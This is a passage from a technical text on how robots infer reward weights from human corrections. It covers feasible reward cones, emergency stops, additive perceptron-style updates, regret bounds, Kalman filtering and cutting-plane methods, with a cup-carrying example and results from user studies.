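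Larian and colleagues extend the idea to any mixture of feedback. Each piece of feedback contributes one or more feature differences ΔΦ. Their generalised behavioural equivalence class, which is the feasible reward set, contains all weights w with w·ΔΦ ≥ 0 for every difference. A correction, a comparison or an emergency stop contributes one difference, and a demonstration usually contributes many. The feedback can come from different rooms or different robots, as long as they share the same features. If all the feedback consists of optimal demonstrations that together visit every state, the class is the same as Brown and Niekum's.

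### The feature difference for an emergency stop

Suppose a person halts the robot after step t of R. The halted trajectory is identical to R up to that point and then repeats the features of step t. The shared part cancels as before, leaving

ΔΦ = (γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + …) φ(R at step t) − (γᵗ⁺¹ φ(R at step t+1) + … + γᵀ φ(R at step T)),

where T is the last step of R. In their derivation, Larian and colleagues let the robot stand still for ever, so the first bracket adds up to γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ). Jeon and colleagues end the halted trajectory when the episode would have ended, so the bracket has only T − t terms. The second version also works without discounting, where the first would give an infinite sum.

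Every term comes from R, and R crosses no rug, so the robot cannot learn anything about rugs when someone stops R, but it can when someone corrects R to C.

A stop can reveal how much the person wants the cup delivered, which no choice among the four paths could do. We can represent delivery with a fourth feature that has weight g and equals 1 if the cup arrives. If the person halts the robot before it moves, and standing still adds nothing to any feature, then ΔΦ = (−4, −3, 0, −1). With the true values of the other weights, the inequality becomes 19 − g ≥ 0, so delivery is worth at most 19 points. A person who values delivery at 10 points would prefer no cup to having the robot follow R, but would be happy with C.

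But people also stop a machine to restart it differently. Someone who values delivery at 30 might halt R to send the robot along C. If the robot assumes the halt would have lasted for the rest of the episode, it will reject this person's true weights.

Where the person stops the robot can cause an even stranger mistake. Suppose the laptop feature counts time steps spent over the laptop, and the person halts the robot after the first of three. The halted robot then spends three more time steps there. If it had continued, it would have spent two more time steps over the laptop, taken three steps and delivered the cup. So ΔΦ = (−3, 1, 0, −1), and the true weights give 3 − 5 − g = −2 − g, which is negative for anyone who wants the cup delivered. The robot therefore rejects the true weights because the person stopped it above the laptop they were trying to protect. A real person would probably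 lift the arm away at once, and a grounding that included this would avoid the problem.

### The shape of the feasible reward set

The boundary of each half-space is a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to ΔΦ. The intersection of the half-spaces is a convex cone. If w satisfies all the constraints, so does any positive multiple of w, and if two weight vectors satisfy them, so does their sum. Each further correction either shrinks the cone or leaves it unchanged.

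The cone is never empty, even if the corrections contradict one another, because it always contains the useless all-zero reward, w = 0. A robot that allows w = 0 can therefore always find weights that fit the corrections, but it may not detect when no other weights fit.

Normalisation excludes the zero vector and fixes the scale of w, which has no effect on which path is best. A simple method is to fix one weight. In the cup example, let the penalty be 1 for a step, a for a laptop cell and b for a rug cell. The correction then requires b ≤ 3a − 2, and a demonstration of C adds a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 2. In the (a, b) plane, the first person is at (5, 1), which satisfies all three inequalities, and the second is at (5, 3), which violates b ≤ 2. However, fixing the step penalty at 1 assumes that steps are bad, which someone who likes long paths would dispute. Setting the length of w to 1 avoids this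 assumption. Larian and colleagues allow any length up to 1, which gives the set a finite volume but keeps the zero vector.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, but it still allows one that is the same for every pair, which is also useless because it makes every policy equally good in the infinite-horizon discounted tasks the paper studies.

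Another reason they need a fixed scale is that their demonstrators are imperfect, and each comes with an upper bound ε on how far they fall short of the best policy. In the notation used here, a demonstration within ε of the best gives w·ΔΦ ≥ −ε for each alternative. With ε = 1, the second person's demonstration of C becomes acceptable, since C is 1 point worse than D. But doubling all the weights doubles the shortfall to 2, which breaks the constraint. The set of weights that satisfy the constraints is therefore no longer a cone, and ε has no meaning until the scale is fixed.

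With correct bounds of this kind, a robot can learn a good reward from people who are all far from optimal. Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 by 20 grids with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. A method that fitted a single noisy-choice model to all the data improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. The result depends on knowing roughly how bad each demonstrator is, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may not be available in practice.

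### Which constraints matter

Many constraints add nothing to the ones the robot already has. If someone changes R to C and later changes C to D, the feature differences are (2, −3, 1) and (2, 0, −1). Their sum, (4, −3, 0), is the feature difference for changing R straight to D, so any weights that satisfy the first two constraints must also satisfy the constraint from that third correction.

Brown and Niekum find such cases by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. They first scale all the constraints to the same length and delete duplicates and any with ΔΦ = 0. Then they set aside each constraint in turn and find the smallest value its w·ΔΦ can have under the others. If that value isn't negative, they discard the constraint. Since a cone has no outer limit, the minimum is either zero or unbounded. Limiting each weight to between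 −1 and 1 keeps it finite.

For the direct change from R to D, the program minimises 4w₁ − 3w₂, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are now the weights on steps, laptop cells and rug cells. The other two constraints add up to 4w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 0, so the minimum is zero and this constraint is redundant and can be removed. The constraint for the change from C to D has to stay, because the first person's weights satisfy the other two constraints but give −1 for this one.

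The volume of the cone can be a misleading measure of progress, although an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes used it to select demonstrations. If two actions are equally good in some state and the demonstrator shows both, the robot learns that w·ΔΦ ≥ 0 and w·ΔΦ ≤ 0. This leaves a flat slice of the cone, which has zero volume but may still contain many very different rewards. Estimating volume from random points also works badly when there are many features.

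Brown and Niekum compared the volume method with their own, which chooses demonstrations until they cover every non-redundant constraint. They used 20 random grids with eight features. Even with ten million random points, the volume method stopped after about 8 state-action pairs, and the learner still chose a wrong action in 19% of states. Their method used about 17 pairs and left errors in 0.7% of states. It ran in about a second, while the volume method took nearly three hours. The demonstrations were free of errors, so the experiment is little guide to noisy corrections, but it is a good reason not to treat a small volume as proof that the robot has learned the reward.

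### When the outcome depends on chance

So far, each path has had one feature sum. If transitions are random, the same plan can produce different feature sums on different runs, and the robot has to choose which one to use in the inequality.

Suppose a risky route is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while a safe route is always worth 5. The risky route is worth 4 on average, so a person who cares about the average will correct the risky route to the safe one. Let the features be lucky arrivals and safe arrivals, with true weights w = (10, 5). The expected feature sums are (0.4, 0) for the risky route and (0, 1) for the safe one, so ΔΦ = (−0.4, 1). Then w·ΔΦ = 1, which is positive, so the correction is consistent with the true weights.

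Suppose the robot uses a single simulated run of the risky route instead of the average. If the run is lucky, ΔΦ = (−1, 1) and w·ΔΦ = −5, so the robot rejects the true weights. This happens 40% of the time, so after five corrections handled this way, the chance that the true weights have not been rejected is less than 8%. Averaging over more runs helps slowly. With 10 runs per correction, there is still a 17% chance that more than half are lucky and the robot rejects the true weights. With 100 runs, the chance is below 2%.

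Expected feature sums are right when the person acts on a plan before knowing how it will turn out, as with most corrections. The prefix still cancels because it has already happened, and the expectation covers only what might follow from the state where the person intervened. Jeon and colleagues let an option stand for a distribution over trajectories and use its average reward. For a linear reward, this average is w times the expected feature sum, so the constraint is still a half-space. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) ranks individual trajectories when nothing is random and distributions over trajectories otherwise. For a robot arm that follows its planned path closely, the feature sum of one path is usually enough.

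Using one observed run per option is also appropriate if the person judged the results of two finished runs. Even then, the answers may not give the robot enough information. They could show that a lucky arrival is better than a safe one and that a safe one is better than nothing, but this order is the same whether a lucky arrival is worth 10 or 100, and at 100 the gamble would be worth taking. The correction made in advance is more informative here because it implies that a lucky arrival is worth at most 2.5 times as much as a safe one.

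*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports an experiment with a similar gamble, in a delivery task where entering certain cells gave an even chance of a high or a low reward. One learner assumed that people compare the sums of the rewards they see. A second assumed that they judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Each learned from preferences simulated under its own assumption. The second learner performed nearly optimally in every case. With noisy preferences, the first did so for three of the four reward functions tested, but failed in all ten environments for the other.

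### When the reward is not linear

The reward is linear in the weights, but the features can be arbitrarily complicated. If a feature falls off with the square of the distance to the laptop, each correction still restricts the weights to a half-space, and the corrections together restrict them to a cone. The geometry changes when the reward is nonlinear in its unknown parameters, as in a neural network.

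*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks. If θ stands for all the parameters, a preference for C over R still means that C's total reward under θ is at least as high as R's. Each preference still removes some values of θ, but the boundary between the removed and remaining values is now curved. If every preference is correct, the true values remain.

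A small change to the cup example shows the effect. Suppose each step and each rug cell adds −1 to the reward, and each laptop cell adds −θ². R then scores −4 − 3θ² and C scores −7, so C is at least as good when θ² ≥ 1. The allowed values of θ form two separate pieces, θ ≥ 1 and θ ≤ −1. Both 2 and −2 satisfy the constraint, but their average, 0, does not. Averaging the remaining parameters is safe inside a convex cone, but here it could give the robot a reward with no penalty for laptop cells.

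If the robot instead stored a separate reward for every state and action, as in Ng and Russell's table, each correction would again give a half-space, because a path's total reward is a sum of table entries. The curvature comes from representing those entries with a network's parameters. The table is rarely practical, since most of its entries would belong to states that no correction covers. Xie and colleagues keep the network and, instead of describing the feasible set exactly, test individual values of θ by counting how many preferences each one satisfies.

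## Computing reward weights from a series of corrections

After a few corrections the feasible reward set still contains many weight vectors, but the robot has to plan with one of them. The simplest method starts from a guess and adds a multiple of the feature difference after each correction:

new w = old w + η ΔΦ.

The number η is the step size. If C has more of some feature than R, the weight on that feature goes up, and if C has less, it goes down. The robot then plans its next path with the new weights.

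### The additive update at work

Suppose the robot carrying the cup starts with w = (−1, 0, 0), so it only tries to save steps. R and E both take four steps and tie, and the robot happens to pick R. The person changes R to C, which gives ΔΦ = (2, −3, 1). With η = 0.5,

new w = (−1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (2, −3, 1) = (0, −1.5, 0.5).

Under these weights, paths R, C, D and E score −4.5, 0.5, 0 and −2.5, so the robot now chooses C. This is the right path, but the learned reward is wrong. The step weight has risen to zero, and each rug cell adds half a point, only because the person's path happened to be longer and to cross a rug.

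The error matters as soon as the robot enters another room. Suppose that room has no laptop, and the robot can reach the goal by a direct four-step path or a ten-step detour over six rug cells. Under the new weights, the detour scores 3 points and the direct path scores 0, so the robot takes the detour until the person corrects it.

| | Weights | Path in the first room | Path in the second room |
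|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (−1, 0, 0) | R | Direct |
| After changing R to C | (0, −1.5, 0.5) | C | Detour |
| After changing the detour to the direct path | (−3, −1.5, −2.5) | R | Direct |
| After changing R to C again | (−2, −3, −2) | C | Direct |

The second correction undid the first by raising the penalty for each step so much that going around the laptop no longer gave a higher reward than passing over it, so the resulting weights violate the constraint from the first correction. The additive update uses each correction once and never checks it again. After the third correction, the robot behaves well in both rooms, although its weights make a laptop cell only 1.5 times as bad as a step, while the person considers it five times as bad.

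Each update raises w·ΔΦ by η‖ΔΦ‖². In the first correction, w·ΔΦ was −2 and ‖ΔΦ‖² was 14, so any step size η above 1/7 would have put C ahead of R. With a smaller step size, the person would have had to repeat the correction.

### Where the update comes from

Shivaswamy and Joachims obtained the update by adapting the perceptron, an algorithm for learning to classify examples. When a perceptron gives a wrong answer, it adds the features of the correct answer to its weights and subtracts the features of its own answer. This requires someone to supply the correct answer, whereas their version, the preference perceptron, requires only an answer better than its own.

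Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, reach the same rule by gradient descent on w·Φ(R) − w·Φ(C), the amount by which the robot's current weights favour the rejected path. The direction of steepest descent is ΔΦ.

Losey and colleagues derive the rule from probabilities, which makes its assumptions easier to see. They begin with a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the robot cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is w, and each push is evidence about it. An exact solution would specify the best action for every possible belief about w. The robot cannot compute this while a person is pushing its arm, so they make five simplifications.

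| Simplification | What it drops |
|---|---|
| Act as if w will become known at the next time step | Any reason to act in order to learn more about w |
| Keep only the most probable w | How certain the robot is about each weight |
| Plan a single trajectory, and treat each push as standing for an intended trajectory C | Plans for every state, and any meaning of the push that the deformation formula misses |
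| Treat corrections as independent of one another, given w | Pushes that only make sense together |
| Approximate the comparison with all other corrections | How good those other corrections would have been under w |

The last simplification produces the additive form. It concerns the integral over every path the person might have intended, which appears in the noisy-choice model with a penalty for effort. Laplace's method replaces a difficult integral with a Gaussian one centred on a single point, in this case R. Losey and colleagues arrive at

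P(C | R, w) ≈ exp(w·Φ(C) − w·Φ(R) − λ‖C − R‖²).

In general, the Gaussian integral also depends on the slope and curvature of the reward around R, which change with w. The formula omits this dependence, so its logarithm depends on w only through w·ΔΦ.

This expression has no maximum, because doubling w doubles it. The robot needs a prior to get a finite answer. Losey and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on the initial weights w₁ with variance η, so the most probable w after n corrections maximises

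w·(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦₙ) − ‖w − w₁‖² / 2η.

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w₁ + η(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦₙ), which is the additive update applied once per correction.

The step size is therefore the variance of the prior. With η = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, so the person's true laptop weight of −5 is about seven standard deviations from the robot's starting value of 0. No one would deliberately choose a prior that makes the true weight so improbable, so it is safer to treat η as a learning rate.

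The robot would learn a positive weight for rugs even without the Laplace step. The update would then use Φ(C) minus the average feature sum of all the available paths, with each path weighted by how likely the person was to choose it. For the four paths with the starting weights, β = 1 and no effort penalty, that difference is (1.84, −2.32, 0.47) instead of (2, −3, 1). A step in either direction gives rugs a positive weight.

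Losey and colleagues checked some of their approximations in a simulation small enough for a robot to track the full probability distribution over w. A point moved across a plane, and the one unknown weight was either 0 or 1. When the simulated person followed the noisy-choice model, the additive update had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller method. That increase is small enough to accept for a rule that works in real time, but a simulation with only one binary weight cannot show how the approximations behave when several features change at once.

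### A limit on regret

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the average regret of the additive update falls towards zero if the corrections are good enough. Let w* be the true weights, and suppose the robot faces n tasks in turn, which may all differ. In task k, the robot proposes Rₖ, the best path under its current weights wₖ, and the person returns Cₖ. If Rₖ is already the best path under w*, the person leaves it alone and Cₖ = Rₖ. The regret in task k is the true reward of the best path under w* minus that of Rₖ.

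The theorem needs two assumptions. No feature sum is longer than some number B, and the corrections are α-informative, so each gains at least a fraction α of the possible improvement, less a slack ξₖ. If the robot starts from w = 0, its average regret over the n tasks is then at most

2B‖w*‖ / (α√n) + (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) / (αn).

The proof takes η = 1 and compares two quantities. One is the length of the weight vector, which can only grow slowly. Squaring the update gives

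‖wₖ₊₁‖² = ‖wₖ‖² + 2wₖ·ΔΦₖ + ‖ΔΦₖ‖².

The middle term is never positive, because the robot chose Rₖ as the best path under wₖ. The last term is at most 4B², because ΔΦₖ is the difference between two vectors of length at most B. Therefore, after n tasks, ‖wₙ₊₁‖ ≤ 2B√n.

The other quantity is the total improvement the person has made. Since wₙ₊₁ is the sum of all the feature differences, w*·wₙ₊₁ equals the true reward gained by all n corrections together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

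total improvement ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖wₙ₊₁‖ ≤ 2B√n ‖w*‖.

Because the corrections are α-informative, the total improvement is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by αn gives the bound. If the robot kept making equally bad proposals, the total improvement would grow in proportion to n, but the first part of the proof shows that it grows at most in proportion to √n.

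The step size does not appear in the bound because, when the weights start at zero, it scales them all by the same number, which does not change the robot's choices. Starting from other weights w₁ adds at most 2‖w₁‖‖w*‖/(αηn), which shrinks faster than the main term. If the corrections are α-informative only on average, the same bound holds for the expected regret.

The bound can be very loose. In the cup example, B is 8, the length of D's feature sum, and ‖w*‖ is about 5.2. If the person always changes the robot's path to C, the bound on average regret is about 83/√n. No path in this room has a regret above 12, so the bound adds no information for the first 48 rounds, and it takes almost 7,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret below 1 point. The robot learns much faster than this. It starts with zero weights and proposes R, then moves to D after one correction and to C after two, losing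 13 points in total.

The second term, which covers mistakes, may not disappear. Suppose α is 1/3 and one correction in ten falls 2 points short. The average slack is then 0.2, so the guaranteed bound on average regret never falls below 0.6, however long the robot learns.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√n rate in general. In their construction, every task depends on a feature that the robot has not met before, and the true weights are always the opposite of what its choice implied. Even perfect corrections don't help, because nothing learned in one task applies to the next. But the construction needs as many features as tasks, so it doesn't rule out faster learning when a robot keeps reusing the same three or four features.

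One step of the proof may also fail on real robots. It requires Rₖ to score at least as high as Cₖ under the robot's own weights, but a robot arm usually finds only an approximately best path. A person moving the arm by hand can produce a path that the planner never evaluated and that scores higher than Rₖ under those weights. The middle term is then positive, and the bound no longer follows.

### Low regret with the wrong weights

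The theorem limits how much reward the robot loses on the tasks it is given, but w need not approach w*, even in direction. For example, with the weights (0, −1.5, 0.5), the robot has no regret in the cup room, so it could propose C there forever without receiving another correction.

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, saw the same thing in a simulation. A robot had to swing up a pendulum under a cost function with four unknown weights, and the simulated corrections always pointed in a helpful direction. With medium-sized corrections, the additive update reduced the regret and the error in the robot's path to zero, but the weights converged to values other than the true ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that the two sets of weights produce the same motion for this pendulum, in which case no further correction on this task could have distinguished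 them.

### Training robots at home and at the checkout

Jain and colleagues used the additive update on two robots, a PR2 for household chores and a Baxter for grocery checkout. Seventy-five of their features described the arm's configuration, the tilt and steadiness of the object, and its distance from nearby surfaces. Others covered pairs of object properties, so the robot could learn a separate weight for moving a liquid over something electronic. In each round, the robot sampled a set of paths and ranked them by its current weights, and a user gave it a path better than the top-ranked one.

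To measure progress, experts rated 2,100 household trajectories and 1,300 grocery trajectories from 1 to 5. The robots did not learn from these ratings. The scores below are for robots that started with no training. Each score is the rating of the robot's top choice divided by the rating of the best available trajectory, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
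|---|---|---|
| Additive update | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Treating each correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Avoiding collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The second row is good evidence against treating a correction as a demonstration. The method in that row retrained on all earlier feedback after every round, and Jain and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by choosing its main setting in hindsight. It still did far worse, because it accumulated examples of supposedly perfect paths that contradicted one another.

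Robots that had trained on similar tasks started with better rankings on new ones, but untrained robots caught up as they received feedback. Transfer was hardest when both the object and its surroundings were new. Jain and colleagues also trained a ranking method directly on the expert ratings, which would be impractical to collect for every home. This method did better on a new task at first, but the additive update overtook it after about five rounds of feedback.

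They then asked five students to train the Baxter on ten tasks and two others to train the PR2, stopping whenever they were satisfied. On average, users chose from a ranked list three times and corrected a waypoint twice per task, and the Baxter users needed about 5.5 minutes. People moved waypoints more often on the harder tasks, where they wanted to fix a precise part of the motion. The Baxter users rated their own final trajectories between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. Seven users are too few to say much about people in general, and Jain and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It shows that a method with a very loose guarantee can produce acceptable motions after about five pieces of feedback.

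### Learning compared with impedance control

Losey and colleagues give the full results of the ten-person study that Bajcsy and colleagues first published. The participants came from the Berkeley community, all had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. Everyone did each of the three cup-carrying tasks twice with the learning robot and twice under impedance control. Before they started, the researchers showed them the desired motion and told them to interact with the robot as little as possible.

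The learning robot had significant advantages in force (F = 86.29), contact time (F = 75.52) and cost (F = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. Cost is the difference in feature value between the robot's motion and the ideal path. A second attempt made no significant difference with either robot.

Participants also rated the robots on a seven-point scale, where a higher score is always better.

| Survey topic | Impedance control | Learning |
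|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences were significant, but the last two were not, so people did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode", which is a fair description of a robot changing its weights and replanning. An impedance-controlled robot is unhelpful, but it always returns to the same path, which people can learn to expect.

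In every task the robot had only one unknown weight. It could learn too much or too little about the laptop, but it could not mistakenly attribute a correction to a second feature, such as a rug, so the study could not detect the kind of error in the cup example.

### Keeping all the corrections

The additive update let a later correction undo an earlier one. Wilde and colleagues avoid this by storing every correction as a constraint and recomputing the weights after each one. Their mobile robot moves on a state lattice, a graph of positions and headings joined by short standard manoeuvres such as a left turn. The user's hidden preferences consist of a cost for each cell of the map and each type of manoeuvre.

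The map in their evaluation, based on a university campus, has 2,752 cells, and one correction touches only a few of them. Very many sets of weights fit, so Wilde and colleagues need a rule for choosing one. A cell with a weight of 1 is neutral. Among the weights that satisfy every correction, they choose the ones that minimise

λ × (squared differences between neighbouring cells) + (1 − λ) × (squared differences from 1),

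plus a similar penalty on manoeuvre weights that differ from 1. The first part spreads what the robot learns to nearby cells, since people usually care about areas and not single points. The second keeps cells neutral unless there is evidence against it. The constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic and convex, so a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time. After 20 corrections from simulated users, many cells still had the wrong weight, but the robot's paths were close to the best ones, even on tasks it had not trained on.

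Limits on the weights can also prevent some mistakes. Wilde and colleagues do not allow any cell to have a negative cost, so their robot can never gain by moving back and forth over the same area. In the cup example, the weights closest to (−1, 0, 0) that score C one point higher than R are about (−0.57, −0.64, 0.21), which still reward rugs. If no feature can have a positive weight, the closest weights are (−0.54, −0.69, 0).

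But strict constraints work badly when people change their minds. If someone changes one path to another and later changes it back, the constraints require each path to be better than the other by a margin, which no weights can satisfy. Under the additive update, the two corrections cancel out. A robot for everyday use would need to allow some constraints to be violated.

### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

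All the methods so far estimate one set of weights without measuring how reliable each weight is. Losey and O'Malley describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop that is near a table. The additive update teaches the robot to avoid both. It would be better for the robot to also represent that it has good evidence about the laptop and hardly any about the table.

They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It stores an estimate of w along with a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related. The update becomes

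new w = old w + K ΔΦ,

where the matrix K, called the gain, takes the place of the fixed step size. With a single feature, the formulas are

K = pH / (H²p + v) and new p = (1 − KH)p.

Here p is the variance of the robot's estimate, v is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections, and H is how much the feature sum of the best path changes when the weight changes by one unit. If all three equal 1 at the start, K is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third, so later corrections move the estimate less. Losey and O'Malley also add a little to p before each step because people's preferences may drift, which keeps K from falling to zero. If the robot is so far from the laptop that the laptop's reward weight has no effect on the path, H is zero and the robot learns nothing about that weight.

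In the cup example, H is zero almost everywhere because a small change in the weights usually leaves the best path unchanged and occasionally switches it abruptly to another. In their simulations, Losey and O'Malley used the unscented Kalman filter, a variant that evaluates a spread of weights and does not need a derivative.

The robot can use its uncertainty in two ways. The formula for the new p does not involve the correction itself, so the robot can work out beforehand which arrangement of laptop and table it would learn most from, and ask for a correction there. Once the corrections stop, it can plan cautiously by preparing for the worst of the weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate. In the example, it would then stay away from the table until it knew more. But because the new p does not depend on the correction, the variance shrinks just as much after a correction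 that contradicts earlier ones as after one that agrees with them, so the robot can become confident even when its teacher is inconsistent.

The filter also assumes that each correction is a noisy attempt at the best path, a much stronger assumption than that it improves the path. Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on simulated people who broke this assumption by moving only the waypoint farthest from where they wanted it. Across 48 arrangements of the room, the filter still learned faster than the additive update, measured by both weight error and regret. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other badly. They did not test the filter on real people.

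### Cutting away wrong weights

Jin and colleagues keep a region of possible weights and remove part of it after each correction. They also require less of the person, who only has to indicate a direction. If an arm is 1 cm too high and someone pushes it down by 3 cm, it ends up 2 cm too low, so the corrected trajectory C is worse than the robot's trajectory R even though the person pushed the right way. Overshooting becomes easier as the robot gets closer to the desired motion. In the pendulum simulation, the largest corrections made the additive update learn fastest at first, but its regret rose sharply after about 30 of them.

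A directional correction is a change to the robot's controls, such as more torque at one joint, that would raise the true reward if the change were small enough. Let g be the rate at which each feature sum changes as the controls move in that direction. It plays the same role as ΔΦ for a very small correction. The rewards Jin and colleagues use also contain a known term for reaching the goal, which changes at some rate b, so each correction implies

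w·g + b > 0.

The known term matters because it fixes the scale of w. The method then works as follows.

1. Start with a box of weights large enough to contain the true ones.
2. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, and take its centre as the current guess.
3. Plan the best path under that guess and carry it out.
4. Let the person indicate a direction at any moment, for example by pressing a key. If they indicate several, take the average.
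5. Calculate g and b, remove all weights that violate the inequality, and return to step 2.

The robot's path is the best one under its current guess of the weights, so a tiny change to the controls would not affect its reward under that guess. This means w·g + b = 0 at the guess, which is the centre of the ellipsoid, so the cut always passes through the centre. Whichever direction the person chooses, each correction therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/d of the volume, where d is the number of unknown weights.

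This gives a limit on the number of corrections. If every weight lies between −L and L, and the robot stops when the region has no more volume than a cube with sides of 2ε, it needs at most

d ln(L/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/d)

corrections. For the pendulum, with four weights, L = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 55. For a simulated two-joint arm with five weights and L = 4, it is 83. With ten weights it would be about 350. In both simulations the estimates did converge to the true weights, but the theorem only covers the volume, and a region with little volume can still be long and thin.

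The guarantee also depends on every correction, or the average of several, pointing in the right direction. Each cut goes through the middle of the region, so some weights always remain, even after a wrong direction has removed the true ones. The robot therefore gets no warning that the corrections contradict each other.

Jin and colleagues compared the method with the additive update in a study of 17 people, who used a keyboard to guide a simulated arm around an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor through a gate.

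| | Cutting planes | Additive update |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, arm | 98% | 80% |
| Success rate, quadrotor | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per success, arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per success, quadrotor | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant. However, participants set the size of a correction for the additive update by how long they held down a key, which is much less natural than pushing a real arm. The study therefore shows that direction is enough when size is hard to express, but it is weaker evidence that a robot should ignore the size of a physical push. Afterwards, one person used three corrections to teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate. The third still counted, although it came just before the quadrotor stopped itself to avoid a collision.

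People completed these tasks long before the weights were determined. With five weights, four corrections guarantee only that the region has shrunk to 41% of its original volume or less. In the cup example, suppose the penalty for a step is fixed at 1 and the penalties for laptop and rug cells each lie between 0 and 8. The first guess is 4 for both, and the robot chooses D. The person changes D to C, which shows that the penalty for a rug cell is at most 2. The next guess is 4 for the laptop and 1 for the rug, so the robot chooses C and the person has nothing left to correct. The correction provided evidence about the rug penalty, but the laptop penalty of 4 is still only the midpoint of its initial range.

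### Needing fewer answers

In optimisation theory, a source of cuts like these is called a separation oracle. Given a guess, it returns a half-space that contains the right answer but does not have the guess in its interior. A correct correction provides such a half-space, because C has a higher reward than R under the true weights but not under the guess that led the robot to choose R.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) applies separation-oracle methods to reward weights, but with pairwise comparisons instead of the corrections that Jin and colleagues use. The algorithm finds a centre of the remaining region of weights and constructs two outcomes whose feature difference gives a cut through it. A person says which outcome is better, and the algorithm keeps the half that matches the answer. The number of questions grows in proportion to d log(dL/ε), while Jin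 and colleagues' limit on corrections grows roughly with the square of d, a difference that is minor for three features but large for thirty.

In principle, a similar method could work with corrections, since it needs a valid cut regardless of who chose its direction. Shi and Knox do not try this, and they report no experiments. They describe their constraints as free of conflicts by construction. This is true because the algorithm only generates questions that earlier answers have not settled, but this design also means that later answers cannot expose an earlier mistake.

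## How corrections differ from pairwise preference comparisons

Changing R to C and choosing C over R in a comparison both give the inequality w·ΔΦ ≥ 0. Several researchers treat a correction as just a comparison that takes the person more work. Jeon and colleagues call the "improvement" reading of a correction essentially a comparison, and *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) calculates the probability of a correction from the rewards of C and R alone.

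If a robot uses only the fact that one path in a pair is better than the other, it doesn't matter whether the pair came from a correction or a comparison. But a robot learns from many pairs, and people who correct it produce different pairs from those an algorithm would show them. Under stronger interpretations, a correction is also evidence about paths that nobody displayed, which is why Mehta and Losey add random variations as rejected alternatives when learning from corrections but not from comparisons.

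### Who supplies the better path

A correction can give the robot a path that its planner would never have found, but the resulting inequality may not narrow down the weights especially well. In the cup example, the penalty for a step is again fixed at 1, and the penalties a for a laptop cell and b for a rug cell are each between 0 and 8. The table lists all six pairs of paths and the share of possible penalties that remains after each answer.

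| Answer | Difference in true reward | Constraint | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over D | 1 | b ≤ 2 | 25% |
| E over R | 4 | b ≤ a | 50% |
| C over R | 12 | b ≤ 3a − 2 | 75% |
| D over R | 11 | a ≥ 4/3 | 83% |
| C over E | 8 | a ≥ 1 | 88% |
| D over E | 7 | 2a + b ≥ 4 | 94% |

Correcting R to C gains the most reward, but it excludes only a quarter of the possible reward functions, because most of them already rank C above R. Comparing C with D excludes far more, because which one is better depends on exactly how bad a rug cell is.

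A robot that asks for comparisons can look for close questions like this one. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. The robot ended with lower regret when it chose the most informative questions than when it chose questions at random. But people are most likely to get close questions wrong. In the noisy-choice model with β = 0.1, a person with the true weights picks C over R 77% of the time, but C over D only 52% of the time.

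### One side is always the robot's own path

In a correction, the rejected path is the one the robot planned with its current weights, so a real improvement either contradicts those weights or breaks a tie between paths they scored equally. A comparison between two arbitrary paths may only confirm the current weights. In the earlier cutting-plane example, the robot guessed 4 for both penalties and planned D. The person's change from D to C ruled out that guess, while a comparison of C and R would only have confirmed it.

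Because corrections depend on the robot's current behaviour, they also stop sooner than comparisons. Once the robot plans C, the person has nothing left to correct, but the robot could still ask the person to compare paths it doesn't intend to take. For example, it could ask whether E is better than R and learn that a rug cell is no worse than a laptop cell. That would help in a room where the robot has to cross one or the other. A correction provides this information only if the robot plans R and the person moves it no farther than E, so someone who always corrects the robot to the best path never provides it.

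### Initiative and effort

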